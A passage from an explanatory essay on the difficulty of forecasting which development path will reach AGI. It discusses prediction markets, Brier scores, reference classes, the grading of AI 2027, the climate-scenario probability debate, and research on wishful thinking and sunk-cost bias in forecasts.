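Questions about paths have all these weaknesses and usually lack a closing date that could help. On Manifold, one commenter objected that *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* "effectively cannot resolve to no". Twenty years of failure would not prove that language models are incapable of reaching AGI, so a trader who bets against them may never collect. A few people can also set the price in such a market. In this one, a single purchase for 250 units of play money moved the probability from 54% to 63%.

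Someone must also decide which path has won. In the market on superintelligence, the creator will judge whether a system is superintelligent and hold a poll on whether it is a language model. Traders are therefore forecasting how voters will label the system as well as how the technology will develop, and a system that combined a language model with a world model could split the vote evenly.

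## Why these probabilities are hard to check, and whether to give them at all

Suppose everyone agrees that the first AGI is a scaled-up neural network. A forecaster who had given that path 30% was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 30% probability sometimes happen. You need many of a forecaster's predictions to check whether the events they give 30% happen about 30% of the time, and the first AGI will settle only one.

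### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If half of 100 events happen, someone who gave every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told anyone which events to expect.

The Brier score also takes this into account. For each yes-or-no question, p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over N questions:

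B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)².

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are four invented forecasts.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | 0.01 |
| 70% | Happened | 0.09 |
| 60% | Did not happen | 0.36 |
| 20% | Did not happen | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.125** |

Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

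Suppose Ana gives scaling a 30% chance of reaching AGI first and Ben gives it 70%, and that 30% is the best estimate anyone could make from the evidence. There is still a 30% chance that scaling gets there first, in which case Ben, the worse forecaster, will score 0.09 and Ana 0.49, where lower is better. Over 25 independent questions of the same kind, Ana would have about a 98% chance of beating Ben, but the question of which path reaches AGI first can be settled only once.

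Ana and Ben could build a track record on other questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to AGI. Someone who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated on AGI, partly because errors compound over time. Cotra's model underestimated the yearly growth of effective computing by a factor of about three, which would become a factor of about 50,000 after ten years. Sarma and colleagues also find no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting deserves more weight for AGI.

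### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster can start instead from a base rate, the frequency of success in a reference class of similar past cases. But AGI belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates differ.

The base rate for a well-informed person's forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 depends on which past forecasts are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as failed, so the base rate for full success is 48%. A skeptic could instead count past forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have gone by. All of them failed, so that base rate is 0%.

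Both classes are defensible but flawed. Predictions about next year's products and companies are easier than predictions of AGI. The skeptic's class would contain only failures even if AGI were a month away, because no prediction of AGI can come true until AGI arrives.

The estimate for a development path also depends on which past cases the forecaster compares it with. None of the approaches that led AI research in the past, such as the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, reached AGI. But neural networks have a much better record on the difficult tests that researchers have set for them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often become "saturated" within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. More history will not settle which comparison is right, so a forecaster has to argue that some similarities matter more than others, and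 should show how much the estimate would change if a reader disagreed.

### Definitions that move

The meaning of a forecasting question can also change before its answer is known. In 2020, researchers introduced MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. Human experts scored around 90% and GPT-3 about 43%. A forecaster at the time might reasonably have treated an expert-level score as a sign that AGI had arrived or was close. When GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, few people called it AGI.

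Raising the standard may have been justified. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions in training. People had also learned that a system could know a great deal and still fail at simple tasks. But if forecasters can change the standard after seeing the result, they never have to admit a mistake.

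Even with a fixed definition of AGI, uneven abilities make progress toward it hard to judge. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also help bring about the result it predicts. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for planning, and companies expected to fall behind if they missed the schedule. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

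The same thing could happen to a forecast about paths. In an invented example, scaling and new ideas are equally promising per dollar, investors divide their money according to a published forecast, and each path's hazard rate is proportional to the money it gets. By the race formula, a 90% forecast for scaling then gives it a 90% chance of arriving first, and a 50% forecast gives it a 50% chance. Either forecast would be correct if published, so its accuracy would not show whether either path was technically better.

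Money usually has diminishing returns. If each path's rate of progress rises only with the square root of its spending, a 90 to 10 split makes scaling three times as fast as new ideas and gives it a 75% chance of arriving first. The forecast has still raised that chance by 25 percentage points, although it overstates the final figure.

A forecast can also help make itself wrong, for instance if a prediction of dangerous AI by 2030 leads to laws that delay it. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, considers such self-defeating forecasts more plausible than self-fulfilling ones in its own field. It notes that for either effect to occur, a forecast must strongly influence its readers, and they must strongly influence the outcome. AI meets the second condition better than global emissions do, because a few companies control so much of the spending. It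 is harder to know how much of their spending responds to published forecasts rather than to customers and competitors.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can check parts of a long forecast before its final date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of a scenario they had helped write with actual events. They were grading their own work, but they published all their quantitative predictions and results.

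| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72%, so it rose only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the quantitative measures overall moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judge most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but admit that some were easy because they were already true when the scenario came out.

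The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averages across categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than AI's abilities. This is reasonable, but a reader who disagreed could use the higher figures and call the scenario nearly on schedule.

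The result also depends on which version of the forecast they grade. METR measures the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. This length grew 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the *AI 2027* team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team displayed, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grade to adjust their dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these events would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing and staff to slow, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that one year's pace is a good guide to the next few. In April 2026, less than two months after the grading, Kokotajlo moved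 his median for an automated coder earlier again.

Two years have settled little about another early forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from an essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade.

### Where panels forecast too little progress

A group of forecasters can be too optimistic about one measure of AI progress and too pessimistic about another, so a judgement of the group based on one measure may not hold for the other. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which respondents predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual score was 81%. But respondents underestimated the combined revenue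 of the companies trying to build AGI by a factor of about two.

The large AI Impacts surveys seem to have erred towards late dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. A good forecast already accounts for expected progress, so a shift this large suggests that progress surprised many researchers. However, the two surveys may have reached somewhat different people, so part of the shift may not reflect new evidence.

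These errors do not justify a standard correction, such as moving every expert's date ten years earlier. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too high for programming and too low for revenue.

### What pace can show about the path

None of these checks directly tests which path will reach AGI. A result about the pace of progress is evidence for one path over another only if it was more probable under that path, and how much it should change a forecast depends on how much more probable it was.

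Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that scaling is enough and that AGI needs a new idea. Progress then turns out slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The forecaster would have given this a 40% chance if scaling is enough and a 50% chance if it is not. The new probability that scaling is enough is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 44%.

A disappointing year has lowered the estimate by only six points, because slow progress was almost as likely under either view.

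The test that Sarma and colleagues propose, whether the most expensive models can handle unfamiliar problems, would be more useful. If the forecaster expected success with a probability of 60% if scaling is enough and 15% if it is not, a success would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. (All these figures are invented.)

Revenue is even weaker evidence. It shows that customers will pay for current systems, which could be true even if those systems never reach AGI. Fast progress can even mislead a forecaster about scaling if developers achieved it by adding a new idea but kept the model's old name.

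### The argument over climate scenarios

Because these probabilities are so hard to check, some researchers think it better not to give them. Climate scientists had this argument earlier. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the 21st century. The scenarios' developers highlighted six as "equally sound", but said this did not mean equally likely, and gave no probabilities.

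Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that to combat global warming, people must assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

In testimony to the US Senate, Schneider (2003) gave an example of what is missing without probabilities. He took two of the scenarios, one with heavy use of fossil fuels and one with rapid progress in cleaner technology, and combined each with low, middle and high estimates of climate sensitivity (the warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air). The estimates came from a study that gave a 50% chance that sensitivity is above the middle estimate and a 10% chance that it is above the high one.

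With heavy use of fossil fuels, warming passed 3.5°C before 2100 under the middle estimate, so the chance of passing that level was at least 50%. With cleaner technology, warming still passed it under the high estimate, so the chance was at least 10%. An overall figure requires weighting the scenarios by their probabilities. If the fossil-fuel scenario has a 20% probability and the cleaner one 80%, the overall chance is at least 18%. If the weights are reversed, it is at least 42%. Schneider said researchers next needed to assign probabilities to the emissions scenarios.

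The IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Some argued that if experts gave no probabilities, decision-makers would invent their own without the techniques experts use to limit bias. Others argued that experts' probabilities might misrepresent the uncertainty, because the models were unknown or in dispute.

*Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many later users of the IPCC's work invented their own probabilities, either by counting scenarios or by spreading probability evenly over the whole range. Counting gives an outcome a higher probability if the developers happened to write more scenarios about it, which is the mistake we would expect from partition dependence.

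The review also considers arguments against giving probabilities. A detailed story has no clear boundary, so it is hard to say which futures its probability covers. The scenario developers could count every future that resembles the story more than any other story in the set, but people may disagree about which story a future most resembles. Some researchers also think that users should judge the odds themselves. The review accepts this for a small group of well-informed users who can question the developers, but not for scenarios with many different readers.

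It concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity and weakest when it is a complex story. By this standard, forecasters should give probabilities for the date of AGI and be more cautious about giving them for a story like *AI 2027*. A list of paths falls in between. Probabilities are as necessary there as for a timeline, but they mean little until someone has written down the tests that distinguish the paths.

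### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Researchers had the same argument again over RCP8.5, a later high-emission scenario. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), the scenario's developers meant it as a high case, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called the scenario "neither problematic nor misleading". They had already argued that it tracked the world's cumulative emissions.

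Even a perfect match with past emissions would not show that the later decades of RCP8.5 were probable. Emissions could match the scenario until 2020 and then fall below it as countries burned less coal, just as AI could keep pace with *AI 2027* for a year and then stall. An unlikely worst case can still be worth studying if the damage would be severe enough.

Readers treated the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 as likely even though it had no probability attached, because it was labeled "business as usual". Other researchers objected that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could create false certainty and lead to costly adjustments later. That is a good reason to show how uncertain the probabilities are, but leaving them out still lets readers infer likelihood from a label that no one has examined.

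### Planning without precise odds

For AGI, Sarma and colleagues take a position close to Grubler and Nakicenovic's. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to avoid building plans around a single estimate. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Officials could likewise prepare for several AI futures and decide beforehand what evidence would make them change course. The proposed triggers include AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

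Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a new law or research programme would change that chance. Separate estimates with and without the law or programme would be more useful.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that researchers have become better at writing scenarios but have few systematic ways to assign probabilities to them or compare their importance. This finding came from a workshop they held with 22 experts on AI risk, mainly the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons and some forms of loss of control. Nor can anyone test the resulting models against past catastrophes, since the catastrophes have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them.

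More detailed models may not help. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Modellers often assume that all the quantities are independent because they lack the data to estimate so many correlations. Many workshop participants doubted that extra complexity was worthwhile with such poor data.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several simple models and comparing their results. Two models may give different estimates of a risk's size but point to the same protective measure as the most helpful, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know. When the data are poor, modelers can aim for the right order of magnitude. Weather forecasters also combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, but models of AGI do not yet have a track record on which to base such weights.

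The main objection to planning without probabilities is that any allocation of resources implies some. Suppose a government could spend $5 million on rules for brain emulation, and the rules would prevent $500 million of harm if emulation arrived first. The spending is worthwhile on average if

p × 500 > 5,

which means a probability above 1%. A government that refuses to spend the money is acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if it has never discussed a number.

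The officials don't always believe the implied figure, since they may doubt that the rules would work or want to please voters. Planners can also look for measures that give acceptable results in every scenario, such as training officials who understand AI. The exact probability of each scenario may not matter for such measures, but someone still has to decide which scenarios are probable enough to consider. Planners who leave out emulation altogether are treating its probability as too small to matter.

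### Giving a range

A middle position is to give a range, such as 3% to 15% for emulation arriving first. The $5 million programme is worthwhile anywhere in this range, so the government can act without settling on one figure. A range also shows readers that the forecaster would not defend 8% against 6%.

Ranges for a complete list of paths must still allow a total of 100%, so the lower ends must add up to at most 100% and the upper ends to at least 100%. A forecaster can't give scaling 80% to 90% and new ideas 25% to 30%, because the lower ends already add up to 105%.

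A range may be too wide to use. *Global-Change Scenarios* grants that forecasters can express deeper uncertainty with wider ranges, but questions whether the results would be meaningful or useful. A range of 10% to 90% is almost impossible to prove wrong. If the event happens, the lower end has a Brier score of 0.81 and the upper end 0.01, so the forecast looks bad or good depending on which end is scored. Readers may also ignore the ends and treat the midpoint as a precise forecast. The review describes a similar problem with sets of three scenarios, where users tend to pick the middle one.

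A range can also leave the decision open. If the emulation programme cost $50 million, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 10%, which lies inside the range of 3% to 15%. The government would need a further rule, such as using the upper end to be cautious or the lower end to save money. Unless it chose the rule beforehand, officials could quote whichever end of the range supported the decision they preferred.

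## How wanting an outcome changes its estimated probability

Desirability bias means judging an outcome more probable because one wants it, or less probable because one does not. Officials have this bias if they want a programme so much that the high end of a range comes to seem right, but not if they quote the high end to defend the programme without believing it. Psychologists have looked for the bias since the 1950s, and it has been harder to demonstrate than most people would expect.

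### What counts as desirability bias

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments and distinguished the bias from several things that resemble it. One is overoptimism, which is giving a good outcome too high a probability for any reason. A forecaster who misreads a graph and expects a cure for a disease three years too early is overoptimistic, even if they don't care whether the disease is cured.

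A correlation between hopes and expectations does not by itself show that hopes shaped the expectations. In 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the American presidential election, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Their wishes may have shaped their expectations, but some voters may have come to like a candidate because he seemed to be winning. Similarly, engineers who already think scaling will work are more likely to join a company that pursues it, so their optimism does not show that desire caused it. The most direct test is an experiment that changes what people want and keeps everything else the same.

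Motivated reasoning is the broader habit of reasoning toward the conclusion one wants, as when a student who fails a test decides that the test was unfair. Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence for it compelling, but they suspect that forecasts might be harder to distort, because events will show whether a forecast was right and an optimist risks embarrassment and disappointment. That risk probably does little to restrain people making forecasts about 2050.

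People who use the affect heuristic judge a risk by how they feel about its source. Their feelings and wishes can have opposite effects on an estimate. Someone who dreads AGI does not want it to arrive, so a desirability bias would lower their estimate of its probability, but their fear might raise it. Krizan and Windschitl report that fearful people overestimate risks to themselves and angry people underestimate them, although both emotions are unpleasant.

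Deliberately overstating a probability does not change what the speaker believes. A founder who privately gives a product a 40% chance of success and tells investors 80% has misled the investors but not themselves. More evidence might correct a biased belief, but it would not correct this overstatement, because the founder's belief is already accurate.

### Predictions about card draws

In the standard experiment, Marks (1951) showed children packs of cards and told them what share of the cards in each pack were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, she asked the children whether they expected a picture card. When 10% of the cards were picture cards, almost half the children expected one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point.

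Irwin (1953) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them. Later researchers varied the prizes, sometimes paid people for accuracy, and sometimes asked for a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Krizan and Windschitl combined the results.

| Question and subject | Samples | Participants | Effect of wanting the outcome |
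|---|---|---|---|
| "Will it happen?", games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| "How likely is it?", games of chance | 9 | 286 | None (0.01 standard deviations) |
| "How likely is it?", contests | 5 | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

In the first result, wanting a card multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If half of a group predict a card when they don't want it (odds of 1 to 1), about 69% would predict it when they do. Krizan and Windschitl left Marks's own result out of the average because it was so extreme.

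The first two rows need not conflict. Anyone who becomes more confident of a card should give it a higher probability, but a wish can change a prediction without changing any belief. If half the cards in a pack are marked, "marked" and "unmarked" are equally good predictions, so choosing the one that pays is a harmless way to break the tie. The effect tended to be largest for packs of this kind, although the differences between packs were not statistically significant.

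Windschitl and his co-authors (2010) proposed a similar explanation, that people lean towards the outcome they want when their answer feels like a guess. Giving a probability feels less like guessing, especially when the experimenter has just told people how many cards are marked. This also makes the second row weaker evidence than it seems. People who can work out the right answer from the number of marked cards have little room for wishful thinking, but nobody can tell AGI forecasters the true odds.

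Bets are even harder to interpret. People often bet more on outcomes they want, but this may be only because they dislike betting against those outcomes. Seybert and Bloomfield call this "wishful betting" and tested its effects in laboratory financial markets. Traders who bet on their hopes appeared better informed than they were, so trading spread their optimism instead of correcting it. Large investments in one path to AGI could mislead onlookers in the same way.

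### Bar-Hillel and Budescu's failures to find the bias

In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours, and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. The draw meant a gain for some people and a loss for others. Participants had to judge the proportions by eye, which left room for their wishes to influence the estimates. In four experiments, those who stood to gain did not give higher probabilities than those who stood to lose, and in two of the experiments they gave slightly lower ones.

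Bar-Hillel and Budescu then used stories about two rivals, such as two firms competing for a contract. Asking people to imagine that they owned shares in one firm did not change their estimates of who would win. Promising them a ticket in a $75 lottery if a particular side won slightly raised their estimates for that side. In a last study, people could win a ticket if the Dow Jones share index moved by at least 20 points in a week, or if it did not. The outcome they hoped for did not affect their estimates, though Bar-Hillel and Budescu thought that a $20 prize for the most accurate answer might have suppressed the bias.

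Other researchers had more success with real contests. Price (2000) divided people into two teams for a darts competition and asked how likely each contestant was to throw closer to the bull's-eye. People rated their own team's contestant 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to win than the other team did. Klein (1999) promised people $15 if a certain contestant won a dot-estimating game. The prize raised their estimates of that contestant's chances only if they had first heard that the contestant had won the opening round, which suggests that people need some favourable evidence before a preference affects their estimates.

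In Krizan and Windschitl's experiment, people estimated their teammate's chances of beating an opponent in 20 trivia categories, and they would earn more if the teammate won. They were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. Overall, wanting the teammate to win did not raise the estimates. Krizan and Windschitl think it made people focus on what the teammate knew and neglect the opponent, who would also find baroque music hard. If they are right, hoping for a particular path to AGI could make a forecaster too pessimistic about it when its problems are prominent and its rivals' are not.

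### Football fans over a whole season

A few dollars may be too little to make people want an outcome much, so Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied people who already cared a great deal. They asked fans of American professional football to predict the winner and margin of each week's games during the 17-week 2008 season. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, less if their margins were wrong, and the best forecaster each week won a $50 gift card. Of the 728 fans who started, 386 completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys. Those who dropped out were similar in most respects to those who stayed.

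Fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games on average. But in every week of the season, fans predicted a win for their favourite at least 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for other teams. The gap was about 19 percentage points overall, and about 16 after Massey and colleagues adjusted for the strength of the teams, how well the fans knew them, and the margin that bookmakers expected. The gap was as large after four months of results as after four weeks.

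The fans did learn something. Their predictions about which games their favourite would win became more closely correlated with the results, while the general tilt towards the favourite remained. A weather forecaster can make the same kind of progress by learning to tell warm days from cool ones while still predicting every day to be ten degrees too warm. (When Massey and colleagues used the predicted margins instead of the predicted winners, the bias was still there but the improvement was not.)

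Massey and colleagues also compared the fans' predictions with the bookmakers' odds. When their favourite team had a 30% chance of winning, fans predicted a win about half the time. They did so about 70% of the time when the team had an even chance, and about 90% of the time when it had a 70% chance. These percentages show how often fans picked their team, not how likely they thought it was to win. An unbiased fan who has to name a winner should always choose a team with a 70% chance, so the 90% figure alone shows no bias. The 30% games are better evidence, because an unbiased fan would never choose the weaker team.

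This study was observational, since nobody assigned the fans their teams. Massey and colleagues partly made up for this by asking half the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win the next game. The same fans were more likely to predict a win in weeks when they wanted it more. But they rated their desire after making the prediction, and predicting a win may have made them want it more.

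Fans might also have predicted wins out of loyalty. Massey and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the bias extended to teams that fans merely liked and nearly vanished when the result was close to certain. Simmons and Massey (2012) tested this by offering large rewards for accuracy. Partisans were still much more likely than neutral people to predict a win for their team. This held even among partisans whose answers to further questions strongly suggested that they believed their predictions. This is good evidence that some of the optimism was sincere, though participants predicted who would win rather than how probable the win was.

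### Why the form of the question matters

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023) flipped a coin to assign each of 269 students a team, red or white, in a recording of a real basketball game. They promised each student a chocolate bar or other candy if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind.

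Some students then answered the question "which team do you think will win?", and 75.4% named their own. Others answered which team was more likely to win, and only 48.9% named their own. Both questions offered the same two answers and should logically get the same response. The difference came mainly from students on the white team, which most people thought was in the weaker position. Among these students, 74.1% of those asked for a prediction chose white, compared with 31.1% of those asked which team was more likely to win.

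Park and colleagues think that people take a request for a prediction as leaving more room for a hunch. In a separate study, 101 people rated how far each question seemed to ask for a hunch rather than an assessment. The prediction question scored modestly higher, at 3.34 out of 5 compared with 2.88 for the likelihood question. A preregistered experiment with 331 students and an endurance race confirmed that predictions were more biased than likelihood estimates. As in the basketball study, the difference came from people who had been given the weaker contestant.

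Asking people whether brain emulation will arrive first may therefore draw more wishful answers from its admirers than asking them for a probability. But probability estimates may be free of wishful thinking only when the wish is weak, such as wanting a candy bar. Experimenters can't test stronger wishes by randomly assigning people to spend ten years hoping that a design will succeed.

### When people expect what they fear

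Strong feelings can also make an unwanted outcome seem more likely. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people with a stake in an event feel alert or tense and mistake this arousal for a sign that the event is probable. In four studies, one of them with soccer fans, Vosgerau found that both hopes and fears raised estimates compared with neutral events, as this explanation predicts, and concluded that pessimism might be as common as optimism.

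Vosgerau's finding, which would imply that people who long for AGI and people who dread it both expect it too soon, has not held up well. FORRT's replication database entry, *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by de Molière and Harris in 2016, and records it as a failure. When de Molière and Harris combined the data, the evidence favoured no effect.

Pessimism can also be a way to prepare for disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl describe a study in which students who were short of money gave higher estimates than other students of their chance of receiving an extra university bill. The bill would have hurt them more, and they seemed to be bracing for it.

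Anxiety can have the opposite effect. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify patterns, some of which could be followed by an electric shock. People were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, as if they preferred not to see them. We therefore can't reliably tell from a forecaster's fear of an outcome whether they will overestimate or underestimate its probability. Someone worried about AI might exaggerate the danger to be ready for it, or play it down to feel less anxious.

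### Whether people learn more from good news

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as a serious illness or a burglary. The researchers then told participants how common each misfortune was among similar people, and later asked for a second estimate. Participants changed their estimates more when the real figure was lower than their own than when it was higher. This seemed to show that optimism persists because people accept good news but neglect bad news.

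Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) objected, in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, that the method could produce this pattern even if nobody was biased, because people can have good reasons to think their own risk differs from the average. Suppose a woman believes that 40% of people get a certain disease and that her healthy habits halve her own risk, to 20%. She then learns that the true average is 30%. Since 30% is higher than her 20%, researchers using this method would count this as bad news and expect her estimate to rise. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so if her habits still halve the risk, her estimate should fall to 15%, and it would look as if she had ignored bad news.

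Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that unbiased people could appear optimistic. In five experiments, they also compared people's answers with what probability theory required and found no optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that the asymmetry survived further tests designed to meet the criticism. In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Jason Burton and colleagues reported a similar asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, which wishful thinking cannot explain.

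This means the original kind of experiment cannot show whether people treat good and bad news differently. They may still do so, but the experiment's results are not a sound basis for calculating how far an AI forecaster discounts bad news.

### How a wish could reach the estimate

Krizan and Windschitl list nine ways a desire might raise or lower an estimate. Most are well known from research on other kinds of judgement, but few researchers had tested them on forecasts. Two are especially relevant to anyone who follows a technical field.

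People often test an idea by looking for evidence that agrees with it, and their wishes can determine which idea they test. Larger models have improved on some tasks and not on others, so people who hope scaling will work and people who hope it will fail can both find supporting evidence if they look for it. Krizan and Windschitl's list covers only immediate effects, but over several years a preference can also influence which newspapers a person reads and what they remember. Half-hour laboratory experiments would not detect this effect.

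People may also demand less proof of what they want to hear. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes them as asking "Can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones. Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave people a test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Compared with people who believed the deficiency did not matter, those told it was harmful took longer to accept the result as complete, were more likely to repeat the test, and thought it less accurate.

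Repeating a test is often sensible, but repeating it only after bad results can mislead. Suppose a new training method is useless, and any single trial has a 20% chance of making it look good by luck. A researcher who runs one trial will be fooled 20% of the time. A researcher who runs up to three trials, stops at the first good result and forgets the bad ones will be fooled about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The harm comes from forgetting the failures, and stopping early would not cause it if the researcher gave every trial its proper weight.

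Even a small difference in how people weigh evidence can add up. It is easiest to see with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A finding that is twice as likely if the claim is true doubles the odds, and one that is half as likely halves them. Imagine a forecaster who starts at even odds that scaling will be enough for AGI, then reads five independent findings that double the odds and five that halve them. The correct result is

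1 × 2⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 1,

which is still even odds, or 50%. Now suppose the forecaster wants scaling to succeed and finds some fault with each unwelcome result, so that it multiplies the odds by 0.7 instead of 0.5. The odds become

1 × 2⁵ × 0.7⁵ ≈ 5.4,

and the probability rises to 5.4/6.4, or 84%. Another forecaster who wants scaling to fail, and discounts the favourable findings to the same degree, ends up at 16%. They have read the same ten findings and can both truthfully claim to have taken every one into account.

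No single step looks far off. Starting from 50%, one unwelcome finding should lower the probability to 33%, but the hopeful forecaster lowers it only to 41%. More evidence of the same kind increases the error. After ten findings on each side, the hopeful forecaster reaches 97%, although the evidence is still balanced.

Unequal treatment of evidence is not always a sign of bias, however. An engineer who knows that an unfavourable test used the wrong settings should give it less weight. There is reason to suspect bias if the engineer would have given full weight to a favourable test with the same fault. People also examine surprising results more closely than expected ones, whatever they want to be true.

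### Outcomes that people can influence

Nearly all these experiments concern events the participants couldn't control. Krizan and Windschitl chose such studies because when people can affect an outcome, wanting it can make it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and is right to expect a better result than an equally talented runner who doesn't care.

AI developers who want an outcome can make it more likely by working harder for it. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of solving a problem if its members work normal hours, and a 30% chance if they want the solution enough to work weekends too. If they do work weekends, a member who estimates 30% is correct, even though the team's desire raised the number. An estimate of 50% would be 20 percentage points higher than the extra effort justifies.

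People can also overrate their control. In one experiment that Krizan and Windschitl describe, participants were more confident about a coin toss when they tossed the coin themselves. In another, people thought they were less likely than others to have a car accident when driving, but not when they were passengers. Some drivers may have been right about their skill. Desire need not cause these errors or the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take. The football fans could not affect the score, so any effect of their hopes on their forecasts was a mistake. A developer's hopes can affect the result as well as the forecast, so an outsider who sees only a high estimate cannot tell how much of it the developer's work will justify.

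## Commitment to a design and the builder's estimate of its chances

Builders are committed to a design when they would lose something by giving it up, such as years of work, money or standing among colleagues. Their commitment usually grows as the work goes on, and that work also produces much of the evidence about whether the design is good. Commitment can therefore distort a builder's estimate while the builder is learning things that would justify a higher one.

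### Sunk costs and reputation

A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can get back. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running a company developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a rival began selling a better one. When the company had spent 90% of its $10 million budget, 85% of people chose to spend the last million to finish the plane. When it had not yet started, only 17% chose to spend a million on the same plane. In another experiment, people who had sunk money into a project thought it more likely to succeed than people who had spent nothing on it.

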